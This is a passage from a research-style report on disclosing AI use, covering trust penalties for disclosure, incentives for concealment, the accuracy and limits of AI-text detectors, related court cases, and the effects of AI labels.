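Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. This adds to *s*, because people who get caught lose trust even if no institution punishes them. Schilke and Reimann therefore suggest in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) that openness may be the better policy in the end. That depends on *p*. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does and has no other consequences, openness is better only when the chance of exposure is more than half.

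In a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some participants were told that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. The sample is small, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. People also expect personal effort in a dismissal letter.

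Schilke and Reimann think the penalty begins when people see AI use as abnormal, which leads them to doubt the user's commitment and sincerity. If they are right, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary.

### Identical work with and without AI

The evidence on whether the penalty for disclosing AI use shrinks is mixed. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) found that disclosure had no meaningful effect on how people rated short stories. The same researchers' later paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, did find a penalty, across 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. It applied whether AI wrote the text alone or helped a person write it. Ratings of identical texts fell by an average of 6.2 percent, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Nothing the researchers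 tried reliably reduced the penalty, including describing the AI in more human terms and presenting the work as a collaboration. The experiments ended in June 2024, when fewer readers were used to AI writing.

People who are familiar with AI tools seem to judge others less harshly for using them. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), 1,026 engineers at a large Chinese technology company assessed the same piece of Python code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9 percent lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Only 41 percent of the reviewers had adopted AI tools. Non-adopters marked authors down by 0.46 standard deviations, while adopters showed almost no bias.

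*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 447 engineers at Microsoft, nearly all of whom used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, with the author's rank and AI use varied at random. Disclosed AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, and the study was large enough to detect a penalty the size of the Chinese one. The reviewers did mark down junior authors for identical work. Some may have overlooked the disclosure in the short note accompanying each code change, although reviewers who saw it were more likely to mention AI in their comments. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, so its staff may be unusually tolerant of AI use.

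Patients may be less forgiving of doctors who disclose AI use. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 participants saw fictional advertisements for family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The penalty was larger among younger participants, so it may not disappear as a new generation grows up with AI.

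It is unclear how much the penalty depends on who discloses. Fortune (2026) describes a test in which people reviewed an identical AI-assisted résumé under the name Emily or James. Reviewers were 22 percent more likely to question Emily's trustworthiness than James's. Fortune mentions no comparison with résumés written without AI, so ordinary bias against women could explain the difference. In the study of doctors, the doctor's demographics made little difference.

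One experiment appears to contradict the others. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with training in machine learning or a related field to rate research abstracts that were written by a human, written by a language model, or written by a human and edited by a model. Half were told which kind they were reading, and the rest had to guess, which they did no better than chance. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in the edited abstracts was 0.83 among readers who were told and 0.28 among those who had to guess. For abstracts written entirely by AI, trust was almost the same in the two groups (0.54 and 0.51). But the guessing group was already wondering about AI. The result therefore suggests that honest disclosure is better than leaving readers suspicious, but it doesn't show that disclosure is better than silence when nobody suspects anything.

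### The effect on acceptance

Changes in trust are hard to convert into the points used in the worked example. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, come closest to measuring *d* in points. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and replaced only the statement about AI use. Six AI systems reviewed the versions, producing 23,652 reviews.

None of the six reviewers gave significantly different ratings when the disclosure statement said that AI had helped with writing, code or research than when it said that the authors had used no AI. Three gave lower ratings when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments while the authors reviewed each step. All six gave lower ratings when it said that AI had done everything.

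Leysen and colleagues also simulated a conference that accepted the top 27.4 percent of papers based on a single AI reviewer's ratings. For the three reviewers with a significant penalty, the agent statement raised the share of otherwise accepted papers that were rejected by 8 to 18 percentage points, beyond the losses from the reviewers' own inconsistency. If the sanction for nondisclosure were equivalent to a 50-point drop in the chance of acceptance, disclosure would be the better choice for those papers only if the chance of detection exceeded 16 to 36 percent, depending on the reviewer.

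AI reviewers may not react as people do, and Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested how an AI-use statement alone affects a human reviewer's rating. Still, their results suggest that authors who let AI do most of the research have the strongest reason to hide it, and readers most need to know about this kind of AI use.

The size of *d* also depends on whether the alternative to disclosure is silence, as in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, or a false denial on a form. The studies of code, doctors and conference papers are more relevant to forms, because they compared an admission with a statement that no AI was used.

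### Why silence does not give people away

According to an older economic argument, concealment should not last. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that firms with good products will prove their quality even if no law requires it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarises the reasoning: buyers assume the worst about a firm that stays silent, so silence becomes too expensive.

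Imagine ten sellers whose products have qualities from 1 to 10. Each can prove its quality at no cost, and none can lie. If everyone stays silent, buyers assume the average, 5.5, so sellers 6 to 10 gain by proving that they are better. Buyers then know that the silent sellers are between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, which gives sellers 4 and 5 a reason to come forward. This process, which economists call unravelling, repeats until only the worst seller is silent, and then its silence reveals its quality too.

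If authors could prove how much they had used AI, those who had used none would do so first. Readers would then suspect those who stayed silent, so authors who had used AI only for spelling would want to prove that too. Eventually readers would assume that a silent author had let AI write everything, and authors would be better off disclosing than saying nothing.

Authors have no reliable way to prove that they used no AI, so the process cannot start. If readers rewarded the statement "no AI was used", people who had used AI would write it too, and readers would soon learn to ignore it. Partial admissions have the same weakness, because a reader cannot rule out that AI did more. Of the 160 AI-use statements Leysen and colleagues read, 61 reported only help with writing and similar tasks such as translation, literature searches and formatting. An admission of heavy AI use is believable because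 few people would invent it. Honest heavy users therefore receive the full penalty, while readers cannot tell those who hide their use from people who used none.

Voluntary disclosure is often incomplete even when sellers can prove their claims. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) gives the example of voluntary nutrition labels, which makers of healthier foods tend to adopt and others often do not. Compulsory labels made the unfavourable facts visible. But laboratory tests can expose false food labels, and there is no comparably reliable test for compulsory statements about AI use.

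The argument also depends on the assumption that disclosure is only a small burden. If it is a heavy burden for some people and readers don't know which ones, a person may be silent only to avoid that burden. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that uncertainty about these burdens can even lead people to systematically disclose unfavourable news.

Drafts and version histories could restart the process by giving people who used little or no AI a way to show it. If most authors published such records, readers would have reason to wonder whether the others had used more AI. This would work only if the records were hard to fake, and it would cast suspicion on honest authors who had kept none.

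### Ways to change the incentives

Institutions can try to lower *d* or raise *p* or *s*. The table compares five proposals.

| Measure | Cost of disclosing (*d*) | Chance of proof (*p*) | Sanction (*s*) | Evidence on disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to penalise disclosure | Falls, but only within the institution | No change | No change | Very few declarations at Canada's Federal Court despite its promise |
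| Hide disclosures from reviewers | Falls until the decision | No change | No change | No direct test |
| Require disclosure of fewer uses | Disappears for exempt uses | May fall | No change | Survey of researchers' opinions only |
| Make everyone complete a form | May fall as disclosure becomes normal | No change | May rise, because concealment requires a false answer | High disclosure at ICLR, low at medical journals |
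| Increase sanctions | No change | May fall if the institution demands stronger proof | Rises | Theoretical models only |

A court can promise that its judges will not hold a declaration of AI use against anyone, but it cannot promise the same of a lawyer's clients or opponents. The experiments give little reason to expect leniency from them, since disclosure reduced trust even when it was compulsory. A promise also does not remove the private burdens that *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) describes, such as the difficulty of remembering what the AI contributed and guilt about having used it. Students who feel more of this guilt are less willing to report their AI use.

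Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences collect AI-use statements without showing them to AI reviewers. Conferences could also hide the statements from human reviewers, as many already do with authors' names for a similar reason. This would keep the penalty for disclosure out of the acceptance decision, although readers would still see the statement when the paper was published.

The disadvantage of hiding AI disclosures from reviewers is that they have no special reason to look closely at experiments an AI agent ran. An editor could read the disclosure instead and ask for the code and data where necessary. Courts have less room to withhold a declaration, because it is partly meant to warn the other side.

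Perlis and colleagues compared editorial decisions on JAMA Network manuscripts with and without declared AI use, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of the declaration from other differences between the manuscripts. A conference could measure the effect by showing AI-use declarations to only a randomly chosen half of its reviewers.

Mohapatra and Pruthi propose dividing research tasks into those for which disclosure is mandatory, recommended or optional. Exempting language editing would spare many authors from writing a statement that tells readers little. It would not help authors whose AI use carries a real penalty, since they would still have to disclose it. It could also lower *p*, because a suspected author could say that AI had only polished the text. Mohapatra and Pruthi could not recommend a short list of tasks that always require disclosure, because opinions varied so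 much in their survey of computer scientists.

If every author has to describe their AI use, disclosing it no longer makes anyone stand out. At a conference that accepts a fixed share of papers, a penalty that lowered every score equally would not change which papers were accepted. Leysen and colleagues make this point, but they also found that their AI reviewers penalised some papers more than others. ICLR has made its AI-use section compulsory for 2027. Leysen and colleagues read 160 statements and found none in which the authors said they had used no AI.

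The BMJ and JAMA journals require authors to say whether they used AI, but few report any use. A mandatory disclosure form may work better in a field where AI use is already normal, such as computer science. Schilke and Reimann suggest combining a mandatory rule with a campaign that presents AI use as a normal part of the job, though they have not tested this.

Disclosure forms can also change how people work. In the experiments in *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, people made pictures with an image generator under different disclosure rules. Those who expected to disclose its use feared that audiences would overlook their creative contribution, and they changed how they used the tool. So if an institution sees fewer declarations after introducing a form, it cannot assume that people are lying.

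Schilke and Reimann argue that compulsory disclosure needs strong enforcement, because otherwise the people who comply face a disadvantage that everyone else avoids. A large enough sanction can in theory make up for poor detection. In the worked example, a sanction worth 500 points would make disclosure worthwhile even if the chance of getting caught were just over 1 percent.

An institution that imposes harsh penalties should demand stronger proof, so fewer cases will meet the standard. Wu and colleagues also find that the harshest penalty is not always best for a platform. When AI content is good, a penalty severe enough to end concealment drives away work that audiences value, and when the content is very good, the platform does best with no penalty. The platform they study earns money from its audience, so a court or journal might be more willing to accept the loss of such work.

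A harsher sanction also does more harm to people who used no AI. If 1 percent of them are wrongly punished, they lose an average of 5 points each under a 500-point sanction, the same amount an AI user in the example loses by being honest.

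## What a detector's result can and cannot prove

The best AI-text detectors have improved a great deal since 2023 and now rarely flag text written without AI. They could make hiding AI use riskier, but an institution still has to estimate how likely a flag is to be right and determine whether the AI use broke a rule.

### How detectors work

Many commercial detectors are classifiers, neural networks trained to tell human-written texts from AI-written ones using examples whose origin is known. Emi and Spero (2024), who work for the company behind the detector Pangram, pair human texts with AI-written "mirrors" of them, so that the network learns differences in wording rather than subject. They also look for human texts that the network wrongly flags and retrain it on similar cases. A classifier needs training texts that resemble the ones it will check, so its developers have to add examples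 as new models appear. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, trained classifiers on peer reviews and found that they did poorly on reviews from language models missing from the training data.

Other detectors measure how predictable the wording is. A language model gives each word in the text a probability, based on the words before it. If the *n* words have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the text's *perplexity* is

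perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their texts usually have a lower perplexity than human ones. A detector can therefore classify a text as AI-written if its perplexity falls below a threshold, which requires a suitable language model but no collection of AI-written examples. But people also write predictably, especially in formulaic genres. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT existed. Four detectors that rely on simple word statistics flagged at least 99.8 percent of the manuscripts. Another, which compares the predictions of two language models, flagged almost none.

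A watermark is evidence that the model's maker puts into the text. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at every step, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. A person writing without the model would use about 100 of them in a 200-word passage, and the chance of using 140 or more is below 1 in 100 million. As with ICML's hidden instructions, the checker can calculate the risk of a false match. But the method requires the maker's cooperation, access to the key, and a fairly long passage that nobody has changed much. A missing watermark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text, since it may come from a model that does not add one.

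### From a flag to a probability

The chance that a flagged text is AI-written depends on the base rate (*b*), the detector's false positive rate (*f*) and its detection rate (*r*), which is the share of AI-written texts that it flags. Of all the texts checked, a share *b* × *r* are AI-written and flagged, while a share (1 − *b*) × *f* are human-written and flagged. The chance that a flag is right is therefore

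(*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose a journal checks 1,000 manuscripts with a detector that catches 90 percent of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written ones. If 200 of the manuscripts are AI-written, the detector flags 180 of them and 8 of the 800 human-written ones, so 96 percent of its flags are right. If only 20 are AI-written, it flags 18 of them and about 10 human-written ones, so only 65 percent of its flags are right.

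| False positive rate | 20% of texts are AI-written | 2% of texts are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180 correct flags, 40 wrong: 82% right | 18 correct flags, 49 wrong: 27% right |
| 1% | 180 correct flags, 8 wrong: 96% right | 18 correct flags, about 10 wrong: 65% right |
| 0.1% | 180 correct flags, about 1 wrong: over 99% right | 18 correct flags, about 1 wrong: 95% right |

People often confuse the false positive rate with the chance that a flag is wrong. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the blogger veryfineprint, who runs a community for romance novel readers, notes that Pangram advertises a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. She or he takes this to mean that a flagged text has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human-written. Assuming Pangram detects 90 percent of AI-written books, that chance would be about 1 in 185 if 2 percent of the books were AI-written, and 1 in 10 if only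 one book in 1,000 was.

As AI use spreads, a larger share of flags will be correct, but honest writers will be just as likely to be flagged. If half of all essays were AI-written, about 99 percent of the flags from a detector with a 1 percent false positive rate would be correct. A student who never used AI would still have a 1 percent chance of being flagged on each essay. Over 40 essays, the chance of at least one false flag would be 33 percent if the errors were independent. More likely, the errors would cluster, so most honest students would never be flagged, while a few whose style resembles a chatbot's would have to defend themselves repeatedly.

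### What recent tests found

The best commercial detectors now do well on text written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared human news articles, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés with AI-written versions from four models. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested newer versions of three detectors on blogs, fiction and scientific writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) ran two detectors on application essays for an American master's programme in public policy.

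| Test | Human-written texts | Wrongly flagged | AI-written texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages from before 2020 | Pangram 0–0.8%, GPTZero 0–2.4%, Originality.ai 0–2.2%, depending on genre | Pangram 0–2%, GPTZero 0–7%, Originality.ai 0–4.5%, depending on genre and model |
| Saha and colleagues | 3,499 peer reviews from 2017 or earlier | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 1% | Pangram 1.7%, GPTZero 4.2% |
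| Epoch AI | 495 passages from before 2022 | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0%, Originality.ai 3.8% | Under 1% for all three when the prompt was simple |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts from 2013–15 | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0% | Pangram 2.6%, GPTZero 15.7% of abstracts generated from the article |
| Isley and colleagues | Application essays from 2020–22 | Pangram 0.3%, GPTZero 0.8% of applicants | Not measurable |

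Detectors vary widely in accuracy. Jabarian and Imas also tested RoBERTa, an older open-source classifier, which wrongly flagged between 31 and 78 percent of human passages, depending on the genre. An institution that picks a free tool from a web search cannot assume that Pangram's results apply to that tool.

These tests probably overstate the detectors' accuracy somewhat. Jabarian and Imas used the threshold that worked best for each detector on their own texts. Saha and colleagues warn that the commercial detectors may have been trained on their human reviews, which were public, and the same could be true of published abstracts and blogs. The application essays are better evidence in this respect because they were private. Each applicant also submitted at least five essays, so the rate per essay was lower still.

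Finding no errors in a sample does not mean that the error rate is zero. A detector that wrongly flags 0.6 percent of human texts would have about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes on Epoch AI's 495 passages. At a conference with 75,000 human-written reviews, the same detector would wrongly flag about 450 of them.

Nearly all the human texts are also several years old, which is how researchers know no chatbot wrote them. People's writing may have changed since. A university could check whether this affects a detector's results by running it on essays that current students wrote under supervision.

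Small details of how an institution prepares a file can change the result. When Isley and colleagues removed formatting, headings and essay questions from the applications, 1,015 essays received a different label, and 865 of these changed from AI to non-AI. Good detectors also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero classified 108 of 500 newspaper articles as human, although an earlier version of Pangram had labelled all 500 as AI.

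Rewriting an AI text makes it harder to detect, though the size of the effect varies between tests. Karr and colleagues found that after automatic rewriting, Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4 percent of AI-written abstracts. Pangram performed well in Jabarian and Imas's test of a different rewriting tool, and Saha and colleagues found that both detectors still labelled most rewritten AI reviews as "AI" or "Mixed". Epoch AI reports that the three detectors it tested missed 10 to 18 percent of passages in which a model imitated a particular author, and about a quarter of the scientific ones. An unflagged text may therefore still be AI-written, and the people most determined to hide their AI use are the most likely to avoid being flagged.

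### Writing in a second language

The best-known criticism of detectors is that they discriminate against people who write English as a second language. It comes from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reproduces. Seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but almost no essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that every detector flagged had especially low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily predict their words. People writing in a second language often have a smaller vocabulary and use common words, which makes their text more predictable.

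In the best recent test of this bias, Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero or Pangram wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had taken an English test, more often than others. These were applicants to a competitive graduate programme, so the result may not hold for beginners or for very short texts. The detector company Turnitin reported a significant difference only in texts below 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

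The problem remains in some free detectors. Several of the detectors Park and colleagues tested flagged a large share of manuscripts by non-native authors, though the study did not compare these with manuscripts by native authors. Professional human editing raised one detector's false positive rate from 25 to 32 percent and lowered another's from 17 to 8 percent. No AI had written either version, so the change can only reflect style. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found the reverse of the English result in Czech, where essays by non-native writers were on average less predictable than those by native writers.

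Many journals allow writers to use AI for translation and polishing, but detectors often flag the resulting text. Second-language writers have more reason to use AI this way, so they may now face a different disadvantage.

There is less evidence about other groups. Some autistic writers report that people and software mistake their style for AI's, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* describes this evidence as anecdotal.

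### A correct flag without a breach

A perfect detector would still flag a paragraph that a researcher wrote in Portuguese and translated with AI, even if the journal exempted translation or the researcher had disclosed the AI use. If the paper had several authors, an editor would also have to find out who used the AI and who knew about it.

*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) argues that people can draw unjustified conclusions from a detector's results about where a text came from, even when the detector classifies texts very accurately. It also notes that the technical documentation for a recent version of Pangram lists AI translations as material the detector is not designed to assess.

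Real detectors have particular difficulty with permitted editing. Saha and colleagues told language models to polish the grammar, flow and clarity of human-written reviews while preserving the content, which many conferences allow. Pangram labelled 3.1 percent of the polished reviews "AI" and GPTZero 3.4 percent, although both could have labelled them "Mixed". Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences cannot currently enforce a policy that permits polishing and forbids all other AI use.

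Karr and colleagues found much higher rates when a model revised an existing abstract. Pangram flagged 64 percent of the revised older abstracts and 80 percent of the revised recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 percent. They told the model to improve the prose and make at least some changes. This goes further than correcting grammar, so some journals would expect authors to disclose it. Still, an author who openly used AI to revise an abstract was far more likely to be flagged than one who used a rewriting tool to disguise a fully generated abstract.

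Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would miss some breaches. An author might let an AI agent design and run the experiments, then write the paper without AI. The detector would correctly find no AI-written text, but many disclosure rules would require the author to report what the agent did.

### Estimating a group without judging its members

A detector that is too unreliable to judge individuals can still measure how common AI writing is. If it flags a share *F* of a collection, the base rate is

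*b* = (*F* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the worst case in the earlier table, the detector flagged 67 of 1,000 texts, and 49 of those flags were wrong. Anyone who knew the two error rates could still calculate the correct base rate, (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 2 percent. The calculation uses the expected number of false flags and doesn't require knowing who received them. He and Bu's estimates apply the same idea to word frequencies.

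The estimate's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the error rates used to calculate it. If the true false positive rate were 4 percent, the same 67 flags would imply a base rate of 3.1 percent, an error of more than half. The same mistake matters much less when AI writing is common, since a true base rate of 20 percent would come out as 21 percent. Chance alone could easily put an estimate of 2 percent off by nearly two percentage points in either direction with 1,000 texts, but with 100,000 texts the margin would be about 0.2 percentage points.

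GPTZero flagged the application essays of 0.8 percent of applicants on average before ChatGPT and 56 percent in 2025, although the programme prohibited AI use. False positives could explain very little of this increase unless human writing had changed dramatically. The trend was not enough to conclude that any particular applicant had cheated, but the admissions office learned from it that the ban was failing and overhauled its procedure.

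The recent abstracts in Karr and colleagues' study are harder to interpret. Pangram flagged 2 percent of those in chemistry and 27 percent of those in theology, which they take as a sign that detectors treat disciplines unevenly. But Pangram flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, so many of the recent flags may be correct.

A group-level estimate also depends on what counts as AI writing. Pangram classified 21 percent of ICLR reviews as fully AI-generated, but Saha and colleagues think some of these were probably only partly AI-written. They also measured how closely each review resembled AI-written reviews of the same paper. The average differed clearly between polished and fully generated reviews, but the scores overlapped too much to classify individual reviews reliably.

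### Two court cases

Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay in November 2024 after getting help from a tutor in the university's support programme. His professor ran it through Turnitin's detector, which gave it an AI score of 100 percent. According to the professor, Newby said that he had used Grammarly but that AI had not written the essay. Newby's parents tried two other detectors, and both rated it human-written. The university still found a violation and required him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

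Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. The judge held that the university had ignored two favourable results from other detectors and denied Newby an adviser of his choice, and that the official who issued the finding had also handled the appeal. The professor had told Newby that he had expected the university to decide for itself whether Newby was responsible, which the judge thought undermined the accusation. She did not decide whether Newby had used AI. The favourable results may have been no more reliable than Turnitin's, but a university that treats one detector's result as evidence has to explain why it disregards another's.

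In *Yang v. Neprash*, a federal court dismissed a case brought by a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota had expelled for allegedly using AI in an exam. Steptoe's *AI and plagiarism in higher education* explains that the professor had not used a detector. He thought the answers differed from the student's earlier writing and contained ideas that the course had not covered. The student had received detailed notice, had an advocate, presented evidence and could appeal. The court was satisfied with this procedure, but its decision doesn't prove that the professor was right. Nobody has measured his false positive rate, and a teacher's judgement of style is not necessarily more accurate than software.

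Other accusations are settled outside the courts. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a University of Houston-Downtown student successfully appealed an F given for alleged AI use. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) describes writers who say that editors' detectors falsely flagged them and who cannot find out why. This is partly because an AI-text detector usually gives a score with no source to examine, whereas a plagiarism checker shows the matching passage, which the student can dispute.

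### Checking, questioning and punishing

How much proof an institution needs depends on what it will do with the result. A weak detector can be good enough for deciding which texts to read closely. In the worst case above, an editor who examined the 67 flagged manuscripts would find 18 of the 20 AI-written ones without reading the other 933. The 49 innocent authors would suffer little harm as long as the editor treated the flag only as a reason to look. But they would face more scrutiny than other authors, so an ordinary mistake in their references would be more likely to come to light. Examining some randomly chosen manuscripts as well would make the process fairer and show how much the detector misses.

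An institution should have a good reason before asking an author about AI use, because the question can alarm an honest person and damage a working relationship. It should at least know the detector's error rate for texts of that kind and length. It can then ask how the author produced the work and invite them to share drafts or notes, without claiming that the detector has proved AI use. If it never told authors to keep drafts, it should not treat missing drafts as an admission of AI use.

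Punishing a student requires proof that the student broke a particular rule. Adelphi's code of conduct requires a "preponderance" of the evidence, meaning the violation must be more likely than not. A flag with a 65 percent chance of being right would seem to meet that standard, but if a university punished everyone with such a flag, 35 of every 100 people punished would not have used AI, and others might have used it legitimately. In most cases the university wouldn't know the percentage, because it wouldn't know how common AI use is among its students.

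Further evidence can make a case much stronger. A 65 percent chance means odds of about 1.8 to 1. Suppose the student's file history contains something that is 20 times as likely if AI wrote the essay as if the student did. The odds rise to about 37 to 1, or 97 percent. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the new evidence is independent of the flag. A large block of text pasted in one step, or a fabricated citation, may qualify. A teacher's feeling that the essay sounds like ChatGPT probably doesn't, and neither does a second detector's flag, because both may be reactions to the same phrases that triggered the first detector.

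To limit false accusations, Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution set a maximum false positive rate, which they call a policy cap, and adjust the detector's threshold to stay below it. Pangram was the only detector in their test that could meet a cap of 0.5 percent and still catch nearly all AI text. An institution could set a loose cap for choosing which texts to read and a much stricter one for opening a disciplinary case.

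### Open use or exclusion from sanctions

Several universities have stopped using Turnitin's AI detector. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites unreliability and bias against students whose first language is not English. Washington State University cancelled its contract in February 2026 but kept the plagiarism checker. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, told instructors that Berkeley, Colorado State and Indiana University were among those that had already banned the tool in misconduct cases. The University of the Free State in South Africa ended the use of all AI detection software from 1 July 2026, according to Nova News' *UFS to stop AI detection software across all faculties*.

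Some of the evidence behind these decisions is old. The studies Waterloo cites to show that detectors are unreliable date from 2023 and 2024, before the tests that favour newer detectors. But none of those tests included Turnitin's detector, so they are not evidence that it is reliable.

Supporters of detectors argue that without them, people will still judge whether a text is AI-written, but less accurately. The admissions office in Isley and colleagues' study did not use a detector, yet each AI-written essay was associated with an estimated 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission among similar applicants. In an experiment, five admissions officers then tried to identify AI-written essays. Shown one AI-written and one human-written essay, they would have rated the AI-written one more suspicious about 70 percent of the time, which is far less accurate than a good detector. Applicants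 cannot appeal against a suspicion that the reader never records, but a university that openly uses a detector can publish its error rates and let people challenge the result.

Banning detectors also leaves teachers with fewer ways to enforce their rules. According to a complaint in the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026), some courses can move to supervised exams, but others depend on written assignments.

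The position-paper track at NeurIPS rejected some papers solely because of a very high Pangram score. Saha and colleagues think their findings need not count against that decision. Their 3 percent error rate applies to short, polished passages, while the organisers looked at the share of flagged passages in a whole paper. If a polished paper had 20 passages, each with an independent 3 percent chance of a false flag, the chance that at least half would be flagged would be below 1 in 10 billion. But the passages may not be independent, because they share an author whose style could cause the same error repeatedly, and nobody has measured how often that happens. The calculation therefore cannot justify rejecting a paper without allowing an appeal.

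Karr and colleagues want institutions to treat a detector's score as weak evidence and never to punish anyone on the score alone. Steptoe likewise advises universities to treat a flag as a reason to investigate and to let students challenge the detector's reliability. This is the safer policy wherever the rules permit some AI use, which includes most journals and many courses. The case for giving a detector more weight is strongest where the rule bans AI completely, the text is long, and independent tests have found very few errors on similar writing. Jabarian and Imas recommend repeating such tests regularly and publishing the results, because detectors and language models keep changing. A detector may be updated before an appeal is heard, so the institution should record which version produced the flag.

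## What happens to trust in work presented as human-verified

Readers usually rely on what somebody says about a work, such as that a person wrote it or an expert reviewed it, and rarely run a detector. "Human-verified" can mean that a human made the work, that a human checked it, or that a named person can be held to account if it is wrong. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Legal advice that someone posts on a forum from memory, under a pseudonym, is written without AI, but nobody has checked it and nobody answers for it. A volunteer might anonymously check an AI-written encyclopedia entry against its sources and find no mistakes, but no human wrote the entry or answers for it. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order that a law clerk had drafted with the AI search tool Perplexity. The order referred to parties and allegations that did not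 exist. The draft had not gone through the usual review, but Wingate answered for it because he had issued it in his name.

Before language models, readers could reasonably infer from a signature on a legal brief that someone had written it, had read at least some of the cases it discussed, and accepted responsibility for it. It is hard to write about a case without reading at least some of it. Now that software can draft a brief in minutes, a signature may show only that someone accepts responsibility.

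### The argument that partial labelling misleads

If only honest people label their AI work, readers who see some labels may assume that everything unlabelled was made by humans. People who hide their AI use then gain credibility because others disclose theirs. They may also gain attention, since several studies summarised in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) found that people engage less with labelled posts.

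A missing label should change a careful reader's mind very little when few people use labels. Suppose a share *b* of works involve AI, a share *c* of those carry a label, and nobody labels human work. The chance that an unlabelled work is free of AI is

(1 − *b*) / (1 − *b* × *c*)

Figures from He and Bu for early 2025 imply that about 17 percent of papers showed signs of AI use and that one in 40 of those disclosed it. If those signs were always right, the absence of a disclosure would barely raise the chance that a paper was free of AI, from 83 percent to 83.4 percent. A reader who assumed that papers without a disclosure were written without AI would be wrong about one in six of them. If 90 percent of the AI-assisted papers disclosed it, the reader would be wrong about one in 50.

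### Experiments on unlabelled images

Psychologists first noticed this problem with fact-checking. In experiments published in 2020, warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe headlines without one, which the researchers called the implied truth effect. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested for a similar effect with AI labels. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with genuine photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images. One group saw no labels. Everyone else saw a label on three of the six AI images, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether each event had really happened.

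A label lowered an image's rating by about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100 (0.27 standard deviations). Seeing labels on other images raised the rating of unlabelled ones by about 2 points (0.057 standard deviations). Some of that increase was helpful, because it was clearest for genuine photographs, at 2.4 points. The increase for unlabelled AI images was 1.1 points, which could be due to chance, and the study was too small to show whether the two increases really differed.

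These figures give a rough idea of how common labels must be to do more good than harm. If a share *x* of AI images are labeled, the average rating of all AI images changes by −9.1*x* + 1.9(1 − *x*). Belief in AI images falls overall only if *x* is above about 17 percent, or 11 percent with the smaller estimate for AI images. This assumes that rare labels have as strong a side effect as the common ones in the experiment, which is doubtful because people may not notice rare labels.

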